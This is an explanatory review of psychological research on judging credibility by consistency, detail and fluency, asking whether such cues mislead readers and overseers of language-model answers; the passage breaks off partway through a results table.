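# Do people's consistency-based judgements of credibility fail against fluent language models?

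## What does it mean to judge an account by its consistency, detail or fluency?

People often have to decide whether to believe an account they cannot check. For example, a traveller tells an insurer that a thief took a camera from a café table in Lisbon. Nobody else saw the theft and the traveller did not go to the police, so the clerk handling the claim has only the traveller's one-page account to judge. It is easy to read, the events follow in a sensible order, and it mentions the tram that was passing and the colour of the camera strap. The clerk pays the claim because the account is fluent, consistent and detailed, although nothing in it proves that the theft happened.

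Psychologists have studied such judgements for decades, mostly by asking people to tell lies from truths. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new case to study because they can write a page like the traveller's on almost any topic, whether or not it is true.

### Cues and the lens model

A cue is a feature of an account that a reader may take as a sign of truth or falsehood, such as its length or the absence of contradictions. A credibility heuristic is a quick rule for using a cue to decide whether to believe something, without checking the claim itself. One example is the consistency heuristic, which *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) describes as the belief that consistency indicates truthfulness and inconsistency indicates deception.

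Rules like this can be useful. Brashier and Marsh argue in *Judging Truth* that people's shortcuts make them more accurate in general but lead to predictable errors in particular cases. How much a shortcut helps depends on the cue's diagnostic value, which is how much the cue differs between true and false accounts. If honest claimants and fraudsters mention camera straps equally often, that detail has no diagnostic value, even if it is vivid.

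The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates the cues people use from the cues that work. Cues sit between the truth and the judge, like a lens, and each has two correlations, one with the truth (its validity) and one with the judge's verdict (its use). *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) gives the number of details as an example. Across earlier studies, detail correlated at −.20 with lying, so liars gave somewhat fewer details, and at −.37 with judges' belief that the speaker was lying. Judges were therefore right to associate fewer details with lying, but their verdicts correlated more strongly with detail than actual lying did.

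Hudson and colleagues classify cues by whether they relate to the truth and whether they relate to the verdict. A useful cue relates to both, and a useless cue to neither. A missed cue relates to the truth, but judges ignore it. A red herring sways judges but is unrelated to the truth.

In the standard equation, the part of a judge's accuracy that comes from the measured cues is the product of three quantities: how well the cues together predict the truth, how steadily the judge's verdicts follow the cues, and how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting. If the cues together correlate at 0.3 with the truth, even a judge who weights them perfectly and applies those weights every time can reach an accuracy of only 0.3 through these cues.

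Asking people which cues they use is a poor way to measure how cues relate to their judgements, the right-hand side of the lens. In 51 of the 58 countries in one survey, people named gaze more often than any other sign of lying. Yet Hartwig and Bond found a correlation of only −.15 between eye contact and actual judgements of deception.

### Four kinds of consistency

"Consistent" can mean several things, and they differ in how easily a liar can arrange them. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, distinguish four kinds:

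- Within-statement consistency is the absence of contradictions inside one account. The traveller would lack it after writing that the café was empty and, further down, that the thief vanished into the crowd at the next table.
- Between-statement consistency is agreement between accounts that the same person gives at different times. The traveller tells the story again by telephone a month later, and the tram and the strap are still in it.
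- Within-group consistency is agreement between people whom someone questions separately. The traveller's companion, alone in another room, also puts the camera on the table.
- Statement-evidence consistency is agreement between an account and independent evidence. The traveller's bank has a record of a payment at that café on that afternoon.

A liar can memorise his story and avoid contradicting himself, and two liars can agree on a story before anyone questions them. A bank record is harder to plan for, because the liar may not know that the insurer has it.

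Hudson and colleagues divide between-statement consistency into four parts: repetitions, omissions (details missing from the later account), reminiscences (details that appear only in the later account) and contradictions. Repetitions raise consistency and the other three lower it, but only a contradiction means that one of the two accounts must be wrong. Honest people forget some details and remember others late, so *When does inconsistency matter*, a guide from the British security research centre CREST, treats some inconsistencies as natural products of memory.

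People disagree about whether a given set of statements is consistent. In an experiment by Granhag and Strömwall, which Hudson and colleagues recount, 125 people watched three interrogations of the same suspect. The most common reason they gave for their verdicts was consistency, which 78 of them mentioned. Of those, 38 found the suspect consistent and 40 found the suspect inconsistent. A trained coder's count of consistency and a reader's impression of it are therefore separate measurements.

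None of the four kinds covers whether an account fits what the reader already believes. Brashier and Marsh treat this fit as a cue too, and it is closer to what people usually call plausibility.

### Length, detail and fluency

An account's length is its number of words, and its detail is the number of distinct particulars it contains. The coders in Hudson and colleagues' study counted five details in a remark about a Christmas Day walk on a sandy, freezing beach: the day, the walk, the beach, the sand and the cold. They counted each detail only the first time it came up in an account, so repetition makes an account longer but not more detailed. A detailed account can still contradict itself.

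Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, uses "processing fluency" to mean the ease or difficulty of processing information. The term describes the reader's experience more than the text. Clear print, a familiar accent and earlier exposure to the same material all increase fluency. People notice the ease but are bad at identifying its source. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise to be hard.

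Fluency and consistency overlap because, as Schwarz points out, coherent material is easier to process than contradictory material. A reader can therefore assess consistency either by comparing the sentences with one another or by noticing whether the text was easy to read. The second way takes less effort, but a reader who relies on it may well miss a contradiction in good prose.

"Fluent" can mean easy to process, but people also call a writer or a language model fluent when the sentences are grammatical and idiomatic. Such prose is usually easy to process, though a grammatical tax statute is not. Polished answers also tend to be longer and more detailed, so an experiment that only compares "good" explanations with "bad" ones cannot show which cue influenced readers.

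### Truth bias and discrimination

A reader can misjudge statements in two separate ways. One is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. The other is poor discrimination, which means having trouble telling correct statements from incorrect ones.

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges. On average, they correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, or 54% overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The table applies those averages to 100 lies and 100 truths and adds an invented, more suspicious judge for comparison. As in *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), a hit is a lie that the judge calls a lie, and a false alarm is a truth that the judge calls a lie.

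| | Hits (of 100 lies) | False alarms (of 100 truths) | Correct (of 200) | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 47 | 39 | 108 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Suspicious judge (invented) | 60 | 52 | 108 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The suspicious judge catches 13 more liars and wrongly accuses 13 more honest people, with no change in discrimination. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies the same theory to cancer referrals. A doctor who lowers the threshold for referral likewise refers more patients who need it and more who do not.

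The two measures in the table come from signal detection theory. Let z stand for the conversion of a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is zero and smaller proportions give negative values. Then d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), and C = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. A d′ of zero means no discrimination. With hits defined as above, a positive C means a truth bias. (Wright and colleagues give the sign the other way round in their text, but their formula and their own results agree with the reading here.)

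Percentage correct can mislead badly when true and false statements are not equally common. Someone who believes everything will score 90% on a set in which nine statements in ten are true. A credulous reader can therefore score well on the output of a model that is usually right, without being able to tell its true statements from its false ones.

### Effect sizes and Bayes factors

Studies of cues mostly report a standardised effect size, d or g. The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual cases, and g is d corrected for small samples. If true accounts average 210 words, false ones average 200, and the standard deviation is 50, then d is 10/50, or 0.2. If both sets of lengths also follow bell curves, a randomly chosen true account will be longer than a randomly chosen false one about 56% of the time. At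 a d of 0.8, the figure is about 71%.

A Bayes factor is one way to weigh the evidence behind an estimated effect size. It is the probability of the data if there is a difference, divided by their probability if there is none. Researchers write this ratio as BF10 and its inverse as BF01. A value near 1 is little evidence either way.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* reports four meta-analyses, which statistically pool earlier studies. Liars and truth-tellers did not differ significantly in either between-statement or within-group consistency. The Bayes factor BF01 measures how strongly the data favour no difference over a difference, which an ordinary significance test does not. For between-statement consistency it was 9.69, so the data were almost ten times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. For within-group consistency it was 1.43, which leaves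 the question open.

### Language models, lies and errors

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) traces models' factual errors partly to this training objective, which favours linguistic coherence over factual accuracy.

Developers then train the model further, often on human ratings. People compare several answers to the same request, a second program is trained to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This training strengthens whatever qualities raters like, including those they like in answers whose mistakes they overlook. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that this kind of training pushes answers towards confidence, probably because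 confident answers look more helpful to the raters. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, so a wrong answer gets no credit for being persuasive.

Most of what psychologists know about these cues comes from studying liars, but a wrong answer is not necessarily a lie. Wright and colleagues use a definition of deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the communicator considers untrue. By that definition, a traveller who misremembers the colour of a strap has made an honest error. Lie detection concerns whether speakers believe what they say, whereas the reader of a model's answer mainly wants to know whether it is correct. A model can produce a false answer on purpose, for example when experimenters instruct it to argue for one, but for most wrong answers nobody has shown that the error was deliberate. Liars also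 plan their stories and withhold details to avoid exposure, and there is no obvious reason for an honest error to show signs of this. Results about liars therefore apply to models only by analogy.

Readers also have less information beyond the text itself when a language model wrote it. With a human speaker, they can consider who is talking, what that person stands to gain, and how often he or she has been right before. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that readers can't make these checks on a language model, so they have to rely on register, fluency and apparent confidence instead. This slightly overstates the problem, since published test results are a kind of track record. But those results measure a model's average performance and seldom settle whether to believe a particular answer.

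### The claim in four links

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) calls this worry the "Fluency Trap". Writing professional-sounding prose used to take effort and knowledge, so such prose was an imperfect sign of competence. Models now produce it easily, but readers still trust it as though it took the same effort and knowledge. When the claim is extended to consistency and detail, it has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

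1. People use these cues. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one cue, hold the content fixed and measure whether belief moves.
2. The cues had some diagnostic value with human speakers. Researchers can test this by comparing human accounts that they know to be true with accounts that they know to be false. If the cues never had any value, readers lose nothing when a model imitates them.
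3. Models supply the cues regardless of truth. The test is a comparison of correct and incorrect answers from the same model. A cue that is even slightly weaker in the incorrect answers keeps some of its value.
4. People therefore judge worse. This includes overseers, the people whose task is to decide whether a model's output is correct or acceptable, and it includes judges in a debate, where two models argue for opposing answers. Overseers may have expertise, time and tools that ordinary readers lack, so they need studies of their own.

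The evidence for the last link is easy to overrate. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, participants who saw no added signals about a text's origin gave fluent falsehoods a mean rating of 6.28 and accurate text 5.78, a difference that was not significant (p = .43). This gives no sign that they could tell the two apart, but a non-significant difference is not by itself evidence of no difference. Showing that fluency was to blame would also require ratings of the same falsehoods in clumsier prose.

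In lens model terms, judgements can go wrong when a cue's validity changes but people keep using it in the same way. If a language model's wrong answers are as detailed as its right ones, detail doesn't help readers tell them apart. If the wrong answers are more detailed, relying on detail makes readers more likely to believe them. But readers could also come to believe all of the model's answers a little more, right and wrong alike, and still tell them apart as well as before, which would be a stronger truth bias with no loss of discrimination.

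## Do people believe consistent, detailed and fluent accounts more?

Researchers have asked people which cues they use to judge credibility, checked whether those judgements correlate with particular cues, and run experiments that vary the cues. Only the experiments can show whether a cue affects judgements, and psychologists have run more of them on fluency than on consistency.

### What people say they look for

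People seldom mention consistency when simply asked how to spot a lie. In *Strong, but Wrong*, Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016) put that question to 104 students and 95 police officers in the Netherlands. Only 14% of the 443 answers concerned what the speaker says. The rest concerned behaviour, such as looking away or sweating. Among the students, 9% mentioned contradictions and 11% mentioned the amount of detail, compared with 32% and 3% of the officers.

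The same people then went through a list of 28 features of what a speaker says, and many more of them endorsed consistency as a sign of truth. Among the students, 74% said that lies contain more contradictions than truths and 67% said that lies are less coherent. The figures for the officers were 52% and 41%, partly because they chose "don't know" far more often. Students were split on detail, with 40% expecting fewer details in lies and 43% expecting more, while officers leaned clearly towards fewer. Most students (58%) also thought that lies are longer than truths, which implies that they should find a long statement suspicious.

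Lawyers and judges hold similar beliefs. Strömwall and Granhag (2003) surveyed 104 police officers, 158 prosecutors and 251 judges for *How to Detect Deception?*. Most of the police officers linked lying with averted gaze and restless movement. Hudson and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that practitioners believe in the consistency heuristic.

People rely on consistency much more, or at least mention it much more, when they have two accounts to compare. In one part of *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018), 81 students read transcripts of interviews with mock suspects, some guilty of a staged crime and some innocent. Each suspect had answered the same 16 questions twice, a week apart, and the transcripts showed the two sets of answers side by side. The students were not told what to look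 for. When they explained their verdicts, 90% mentioned consistency across the two interviews, 58% mentioned detail or knowledge, and 7% mentioned consistency within a single interview.

The 90% figure depends heavily on that layout, which encourages readers to compare the columns. For a reader with only one account, 7% may be more relevant, although the suspects' short factual answers left little room for self-contradiction.

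People who cite the same cue can disagree about whether it is present. Granhag and Strömwall's viewers all saw the same recordings of one suspect's three interviews, but they split 38 to 40 over whether the interviews were consistent. Their answers also don't show whether they judged consistency before reaching a verdict. A viewer who disliked the suspect from the start may have looked for discrepancies and then given them as the reason for the verdict.

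Hudson and colleagues tested self-reports directly. Their 285 participants first rated how strongly various cues point to honesty or deception. Each then read four pairs of statements, which the same person had made a week apart about a memorable event, and judged whether that person was lying. If people know which cues they use, those who put great weight on a cue in the questionnaire should also be the ones whose verdicts follow it most closely. The correlations were close to zero: −.03 for detail, −.04 for contradictions and −.13 for consistency. (Because the questionnaire put honesty at the low end of its scale, good insight would show up as a negative number. There may be a trace of insight about consistency, but not much more.)

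### Consistency

Although people described their own use of cues badly, participants in this study were more likely to call a pair of statements true the more consistent they found it. The coefficient for overall consistency was 2.47, compared with 0.55 for detail on the same rating scale. Participants' impressions of consistency correlated strongly with the number of contradictions (r = −.73) and repetitions (r = .64) they thought they saw, but only weakly with details that appeared only in the second statement (r = −.20).

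Two things weaken this result as evidence about consistency itself. Participants gave their verdict before they rated the statements, so some may have decided that a person was lying and then rated the account lower as a result. Their ratings of detail matched the counts of trained coders, but their ratings of contradictions, omissions and repetitions did not reliably match. Participants' impressions of consistency predicted belief, but those impressions were only loosely related to the discrepancies a coder would find.

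Street and Masip (2015), in *The Source of the Truth Bias*, avoided the first problem by having different people judge consistency and truthfulness. They wanted to explain why truth bias declines when viewers judge a speaker's truthfulness after each of three answers. In the first experiment, 83 students judged 12 speakers, half of whom were lying, and called 61% of them truthful after one answer, 56% after two and 54% after three.

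A popular explanation is that people believe by reflex and need time to become critical. Street and Masip found little support for it:

- In the first experiment, trust also fell when they played the answers in reverse order, so the speakers were not simply becoming less convincing. Total viewing time did not predict how far it fell.
- In the second, some viewers had only the sound and others only the picture. Theories that tie snap judgements to visual information predict more trust from the picture alone, but the difference between the groups was not significant.
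- In the third, some viewers saw only the first eight seconds of each answer. They too became less trusting, though they had far less time to think.

Street and Masip conclude that giving repeated verdicts makes people less trusting. But none of these experiments included viewers who gave a single verdict at the end, so the effect of judging repeatedly is hard to separate from the effect of having more answers to compare.

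In the fourth experiment, Street and Masip had another 49 students rate how consistent each speaker's answers were, and used the ratings to divide the speakers into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They then reanalysed the verdicts of 146 people who had watched the full recordings in three earlier experiments. Depending on the experiment, belief in the less consistent speakers fell by 10 to 19 percentage points after the first answer, compared with 1 to 3 points for the more consistent speakers. The pooled effect was medium-sized (g = 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). It also appeared among people who had only heard the speakers, but not among people who had only seen them, as one would expect if the words mattered.

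This is still a correlation, because nobody varied how consistent the speakers were. With only 12 speakers, the less consistent half may have differed in other ways, such as hesitating more.

Experiments with mock jurors, people who play the part of a jury, have found mixed effects of consistency. In Berman and Cutler (1996), mock jurors convicted less often when an eyewitness in a simulated trial gave inconsistent testimony. But when Brewer and Burke (2002) varied both the consistency and the confidence of a witness, confidence had a much stronger influence. Contradictions can therefore make a witness less credible, but jurors may forgive or overlook them if the witness sounds sure.

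### Coherence and the story model

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model explains why the organisation of an account might matter as much as the absence of contradictions. On their theory, jurors arrange the evidence into a story rather than adding it up piece by piece, and they fill the gaps with what they know about how people usually behave. They then learn from the judge what each possible verdict means, and choose the verdict that fits their story best.

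Jurors' trust in the story depends on how much of the evidence it covers, how coherent it is, and whether another story would explain the evidence equally well. In the model, a coherent story contains no contradictions, matches what the juror believes about the world, and has no missing parts. Within-statement consistency is only the first of these, so a story may be free of contradictions and still seem implausible or incomplete.

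Pennington and Hastie tested the model in 1988 by rearranging the evidence from a murder trial. Some mock jurors received one side's evidence in the order the events happened and the other side's witness by witness, as in a real trial. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of jurors voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defence's did. When both sides' evidence was ordered the same way, about 60% voted to convict.

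The jurors had the same evidence in every condition, so the order caused the difference. This is the best experimental evidence that coherence persuades, but it doesn't separate the effect of coherence from that of fluency. A chronological account is easier to follow than one told out of order, and some jurors may have responded to that ease rather than to the coherence.

### Detail

In Hartwig and Bond's meta-analysis, detail correlated moderately with belief. Experiments suggest that the kind of detail matters more than the amount.

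In *Perceived memory credibility*, Nadel and Simon (2024) invented short memories and had 825 students in two studies rate them. They distinguished episodic details, which belong to a particular event, from background details, which surround it. In one example, the narrator recalls feeding leaves to a giraffe at a zoo event the year before while holding a beer, which counts as four episodic details. In a memory about travelling, the fact that the narrator's grandfather was a pilot is a background detail.

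In the first study, 532 participants read 30 memories with different proportions of episodic details and background. They found memories made up wholly or mostly of episodic details the most credible, and those made up only of background the least. The mixture accounted for about 12% of the variation in believability ratings after controlling for differences between participants and other factors. Nadel and Simon kept the number of words roughly equal across the mixtures, so length cannot explain the result.

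The number of details had a smaller, irregular effect. Participants rated purely episodic memories most credible when they had 6 details, less credible with 18 and least credible with 12. For purely background memories, the number made no difference. Every participant read the same texts, with only two memories for each combination, so quirks of a few texts could explain the irregular pattern. Still, the results count against a simple rule that more detail makes an account more believable.

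A second study, with 293 participants, used only episodic details and compared two kinds. Thoughts, feelings and other people's reactions made a memory more credible than times, places and weather did. Unlike in the first study, the longer, more detailed versions were clearly more credible.

Trivial details can persuade people too. Nadel and Simon recount a 1989 experiment in which Bell and Loftus asked mock jurors to rate statements by a prosecutor and an eyewitness. The jurors found statements with specific details more believable, even when the details had nothing to do with the crime. Jurors might have some reason to respond this way, since a witness who remembers irrelevant details may have been paying attention. But a liar can easily invent such details.

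The testimony of John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, is a well-known case from outside the laboratory. Dean described White House conversations to the Watergate committee at great length, and committee members remarked on his command of detail. Nadel and Simon relate that transcripts of Nixon's tapes later showed Dean was right about the gist of the conversations but wrong about many details.

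### Length

Most longer accounts also contain more detail, so the effect of length alone is hard to isolate. Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019), in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, summarise an experiment by Vrij and Baxter in which viewers tended to believe long descriptions and disbelieve short denials.

Cash and colleagues' own two experiments showed this less clearly. Speakers in short videos either described a simple action, such as bouncing a ball, or denied that it had happened. The descriptions lasted 10 to 18 seconds and the denials 2 to 4. In the first experiment, the 116 viewers believed descriptions more than denials when speakers talked about someone else's actions (d = 0.26), but believed denials more when speakers talked about their own (d = 0.33). In the second experiment, with 125 viewers and more speakers, viewers believed descriptions slightly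 more overall (d = 0.24).

These effects are modest, given that the statements were several times as long. Length may not even be the cause, because denials and descriptions also differ in other ways, and people may distrust denials of any length.

Explanations are a somewhat different case, because a longer one can mention more causes. Zemla and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, had people rate explanations from sources such as the internet forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Raters preferred complex explanations with more causal mechanisms, although philosophers often treat simplicity as a virtue. In experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues (2017), people also preferred concrete details to abstract summaries. They often did not penalise details irrelevant to the cause, but they did mark down explanations that left out the causal point.

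In both cases people rated how good an explanation was, and someone can find an explanation satisfying without being convinced that it is true. People also seem to prefer more content, not necessarily more words. When the students in Masip and colleagues' study gave reasons for their verdicts, 27% mentioned clear or concise answers, more often as a sign of truth than of lying. A reader may therefore like an explanation that adds a second cause but dislike one that describes a single cause at twice the length.

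### Fluency

The experiments on fluency are the easiest to interpret, because a researcher can make a sentence harder to read without changing its words. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that stood out and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the easier-to-read statements true more often.

Rhyme and repetition make statements easier to process, and both can make them seem truer. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) gave people unfamiliar sayings in rhyming and non-rhyming versions, such as "Woes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Readers rated the rhyming versions as describing human behaviour more accurately, but the advantage shrank when the researchers told them to separate the content from the wording. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) conducted a meta-analysis of 51 studies and found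 that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation.

These experiments provide causal evidence, but only for a narrow situation. Readers typically judge a single line of trivia, with no idea whether it is true and nothing at stake. With so little else to go on, even a faint feeling of ease can sway their answer. The experiments don't show that legible type would make a page of bad argument convincing. Experiments by Christian Unkelbach have also shown that people can learn to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood, so ease doesn't always make a statement seem truer.

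Readers find essentially the same content more credible when it is written in short words rather than long ones, partly because it is easier to understand. Oppenheimer (2006) also found that people thought writers less intelligent when their texts were full of needlessly long words. Extra material makes an account more credible when it explains something or makes the episode more specific, but it can make the account less credible when it only makes the reader work harder.

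A writer's apparent ability has one of the strongest known relationships with belief. Hartwig and Bond combined 153 samples of judges and examined 66 cues. Judges' impression that a speaker was incompetent correlated at .59 with their verdict that the speaker was lying, well above the figure for detail. As with Hudson and colleagues' ratings, the direction of cause is uncertain, since a person who has decided that a speaker is lying may also call the speaker incompetent. If the impression comes first, fluent prose could gain belief both by being easy to read and by making its author seem to know the subject.

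Practice can make speakers more convincing. Cash and colleagues showed viewers some statements that speakers were making for the first time and others that they were making for the third, without showing the earlier attempts. Viewers were more inclined to believe the practised statements, by 0.65 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second. Cash and colleagues suggest that practice made the delivery more fluid, though they did not measure this. Practice helped both honest speakers and liars, and in the first experiment viewers were also worse at telling truths from lies when the statements were practised.

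## How well do these cues separate true accounts from lies told by people?

Believing consistent, detailed accounts would serve people well if such accounts were more often true. Hartwig and Bond give two possible explanations for why people detect lies poorly. People may rely on the wrong cues, in which case better advice should help, or the cues may differ so little between liars and truth-tellers that even perfect advice would barely help. The second explanation fits most kinds of consistency, but better advice could help somewhat with judging detail.

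### Four meta-analyses of consistency

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 257 effect sizes from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. In a typical study of this kind, experimenters tell some participants to lie about what they did or saw and others to tell the truth, then compare the statements. A positive g in the table means truth-tellers were more consistent than liars.

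| Kind of consistency | g | p | Bayes factor | Best accuracy with this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-statement | 0.22 | .026 | 1.90 for a difference | 54% |
| Between-statement | 0.05 | .570 | 9.69 for no difference | 51% |
| Within-group | 0.39 | .242 | 1.43 for no difference | 58% |
| Statement-evidence | 1.38 | < .001 | infinite (as reported), for a difference | 75% |

Only agreement with independent evidence clearly separates true accounts from lies. The two also differ in how consistent each statement is with itself. That difference is statistically significant, but the evidence for it is weak, because the data are less than twice as likely with a real difference as without one. It also comes mainly from a few outright contradictions, so a handful of unusual statements could have produced it.

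The within-group figure is larger but much less certain. Its p value of .242 implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.3 to 1.0, so lying groups could be anywhere from slightly more consistent than honest ones to far less consistent.

### From effect size to accuracy

The last column of the table gives the share of accounts that a judge could classify correctly with one cue. Suppose that half the accounts are true, and that the consistency scores of liars and truth-tellers follow bell curves with the same spread and with averages g standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between the two averages, and the judge calls accounts above it true and the rest false.

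The truth-tellers' average is then g/2 above the cut-off. Let Φ(x) stand for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its middle. The share of truth-tellers above the cut-off is Φ(g/2), and by symmetry the same share of liars falls below it. So:

accuracy = Φ(g/2)

For agreement with evidence, g/2 is 0.69 and Φ(0.69) is about 0.75. With no difference at all, Φ(0) is 0.5, which is guessing. (The earlier figures for picking out the longer of two accounts were a little higher for the same effect size, because there the reader had one true and one false account to compare.)

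These figures are for an ideal judge who, unlike ordinary readers, scores consistency as well as a trained coder and knows where to put the cut-off. The 54% for within-statement consistency matches the average accuracy in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, but the judges there could use any cue, so the match doesn't show that they used this one.

The bell curve is the weakest assumption, because most accounts contain no contradictions. For a rare cue, a likelihood ratio is more informative. It is the probability of seeing the cue if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In an invented example, 10 in 100 liars and 4 in 100 truth-tellers contradict themselves. The likelihood ratio of a contradiction is then 4/10, or 0.4, which counts noticeably against the account. The likelihood ratio of finding no contradiction is 96/90, or about 1.07, which is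 almost no evidence in its favour.

A judge who disbelieved only the self-contradicting speakers would be right about 106 of the 200 speakers, or 53%. So a contradiction can be worth noticing, even though an account's consistency is very weak evidence that it is true.

### Why liars are so consistent

In 1999, Granhag and Strömwall proposed an explanation that psychologists call "repeat versus reconstruct". An honest person who tells a story again reconstructs it from memory, losing some details and recovering others. A liar has no such memory and instead repeats a prepared story. Honest accounts can therefore vary more than false ones.

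Liars also have a motive to repeat themselves, because they share the common belief that inconsistency is a sign of lying. *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information* (2019) describes an experiment by Deeb and colleagues in which participants described two events in each of two interviews. Among the liars, who had invented one of the events, 45% said they had tried to stay consistent across the interviews, compared with 8% of the truth-tellers. Many of the liars had deliberately repeated less of the true part so that the true and false parts would be equally consistent.

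The pooled between-statement result also doesn't show that liars are more consistent than truth-tellers, as they would be if repetition were the only factor. It therefore gives readers no reason to treat consistency as a sign of lying. A plausible explanation is that preparation makes liars about as consistent as real memory makes honest people.

Some experiments with pairs found more consistency between liars than between truth-tellers. In one by Wagenaar and Dalderop (1994), six pairs visited a zoo and six invented a visit together, and partners who lied agreed with each other more. Twelve pairs is a very small sample, but Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) found a similar pattern with pairs who had either eaten lunch together or invented the lunch.

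Vredeveldt and Wagenaar (2013) found the opposite pattern in children, with pairs aged 8 to 10 agreeing more when they were telling the truth. Younger liars may not see the need to agree on a story, or may be worse at keeping to one. Mixed findings like these help explain why the within-group average is so uncertain.

### Contradictions, omissions and added details

Direct contradictions are rare in experiments with repeated interviews. In one by Granhag and Strömwall (2002), participants watched a staged violent event and described it three times over 11 days. Half of them lied to protect the attackers, but nobody contradicted themselves on the points the researchers coded. The lunch experiment produced three contradictions in total, too few to analyse.

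Most of the variation between statements therefore consists of omissions and added details, and these don't point reliably in either direction:

- In the staged-violence experiment, liars and truth-tellers repeated and omitted similar shares of details, but liars added more new ones.
- In the lunch experiment, repetitions and omissions again didn't differ, but truth-tellers added more.
- Strömwall and Granhag (2005) interviewed 11-year-olds twice, a week apart, about a magician's show that they had either seen or imagined. Those who had seen it both omitted more and added more.

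The odd result in the first experiment may have arisen because its truth-tellers had a long time to prepare their story and so had less to reconstruct. Whatever the reason, someone who hears a new detail in a second interview can't infer much from it. Counting omissions, additions and contradictions together as "inconsistency" also mixes one cue that may have some value with two that have little.

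The importance of the detail should also matter. An honest traveller may forget the colour of a camera strap but is unlikely to forget whether the camera was stolen from a table or a hotel room. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* recommends that future studies separate central inconsistencies from peripheral ones, which would show whether many trivial discrepancies are obscuring a few serious ones.

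### Detail as a cue

Most other cues are weak too. According to *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 review of 120 studies found that nearly three-quarters of 158 cues had no relation to deception. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a median effect size of d = 0.10 across 88 cues. A cue with that effect size allows 52% accuracy by the formula above.

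Bogaard and colleagues consider the evidence mixed for clarity, the cue on their list closest to fluency, although half of their 246 participants expected lies to be less clear. They count inconsistency as a useful cue, but they base this on older reviews that the four meta-analyses now call into question.

Detail has more support than any other verbal cue, though estimates of its size vary:

- DePaulo and colleagues' average for detail was d = 0.3, according to Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*. That allows an accuracy of 56%.
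- Hartwig and Bond's correlation of −.20 between detail and lying is equivalent to a d of about 0.4, or 58%.
- Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, cite a later estimate of 0.55, or 61%.

The effect of detail is larger for alibis, where Lob and colleagues cite a d of 0.94 (68%). They also cite simulations by Luke (2019) suggesting that selective publication and small samples have inflated the effect sizes of other deception cues, but not of detail.

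The difference has two common explanations. According to reality monitoring theory, memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than imagined events do, because those memories began as perceptions. Liars also have reason to avoid inventing details that somebody might check. In line with the second explanation, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* combines 28 comparisons and finds that truth-tellers give more details that an interviewer could check (d = 0.49), such as a witness's name or a card payment.

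### Judging by detail alone

If detail is the best cue, people might do better by ignoring everything else. Verschuere and colleagues tested this in nine studies. The first three used alibis written by students. Some students had walked around a campus, while others had staged the theft of an exam there and then pretended to have been on an ordinary walk. Some judges rated how truthful each alibi was. Others, who did not know that the study was about lying, rated only how detailed it was or only how much of it someone could check.

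In the second and third studies, with 338 judges in all, ratings of truthfulness were almost the same for true and false alibis (d = 0.06), while ratings of detail were clearly higher for true ones (d = 1.11). The figure for detail measures how consistently the judges' average ratings separated truths from lies, not how far the alibis themselves differed, so it can't be compared with the effect sizes for detail above or used in the accuracy formula. The researchers also averaged each alibi's ratings across judges and used a cut-off from one study to classify the alibis in the other. Ratings of detail classified 65% to 67% of alibis correctly, and ratings of truthfulness 50% to 52%.

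Later studies gave judges a rule for turning their rating into a verdict. In the sixth study, four interviewers spoke to 44 people face to face, rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and judged those who scored 6 or more to be truthful. They correctly classified 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars.

The eighth and ninth studies compared detail alone with a set of four cues: detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Zickfeld and Elbæk repeated that comparison with 549 new participants in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (2025). Lob and colleagues ran three further studies in which some judges followed the detail rule and others used whatever cues they liked.

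| Study | Participants | Correct by detail alone | Correct in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, study 6 | 4 interviewers | 79% | none |
| Verschuere and colleagues, study 8 | 99 | 59% | 54% (four cues) |
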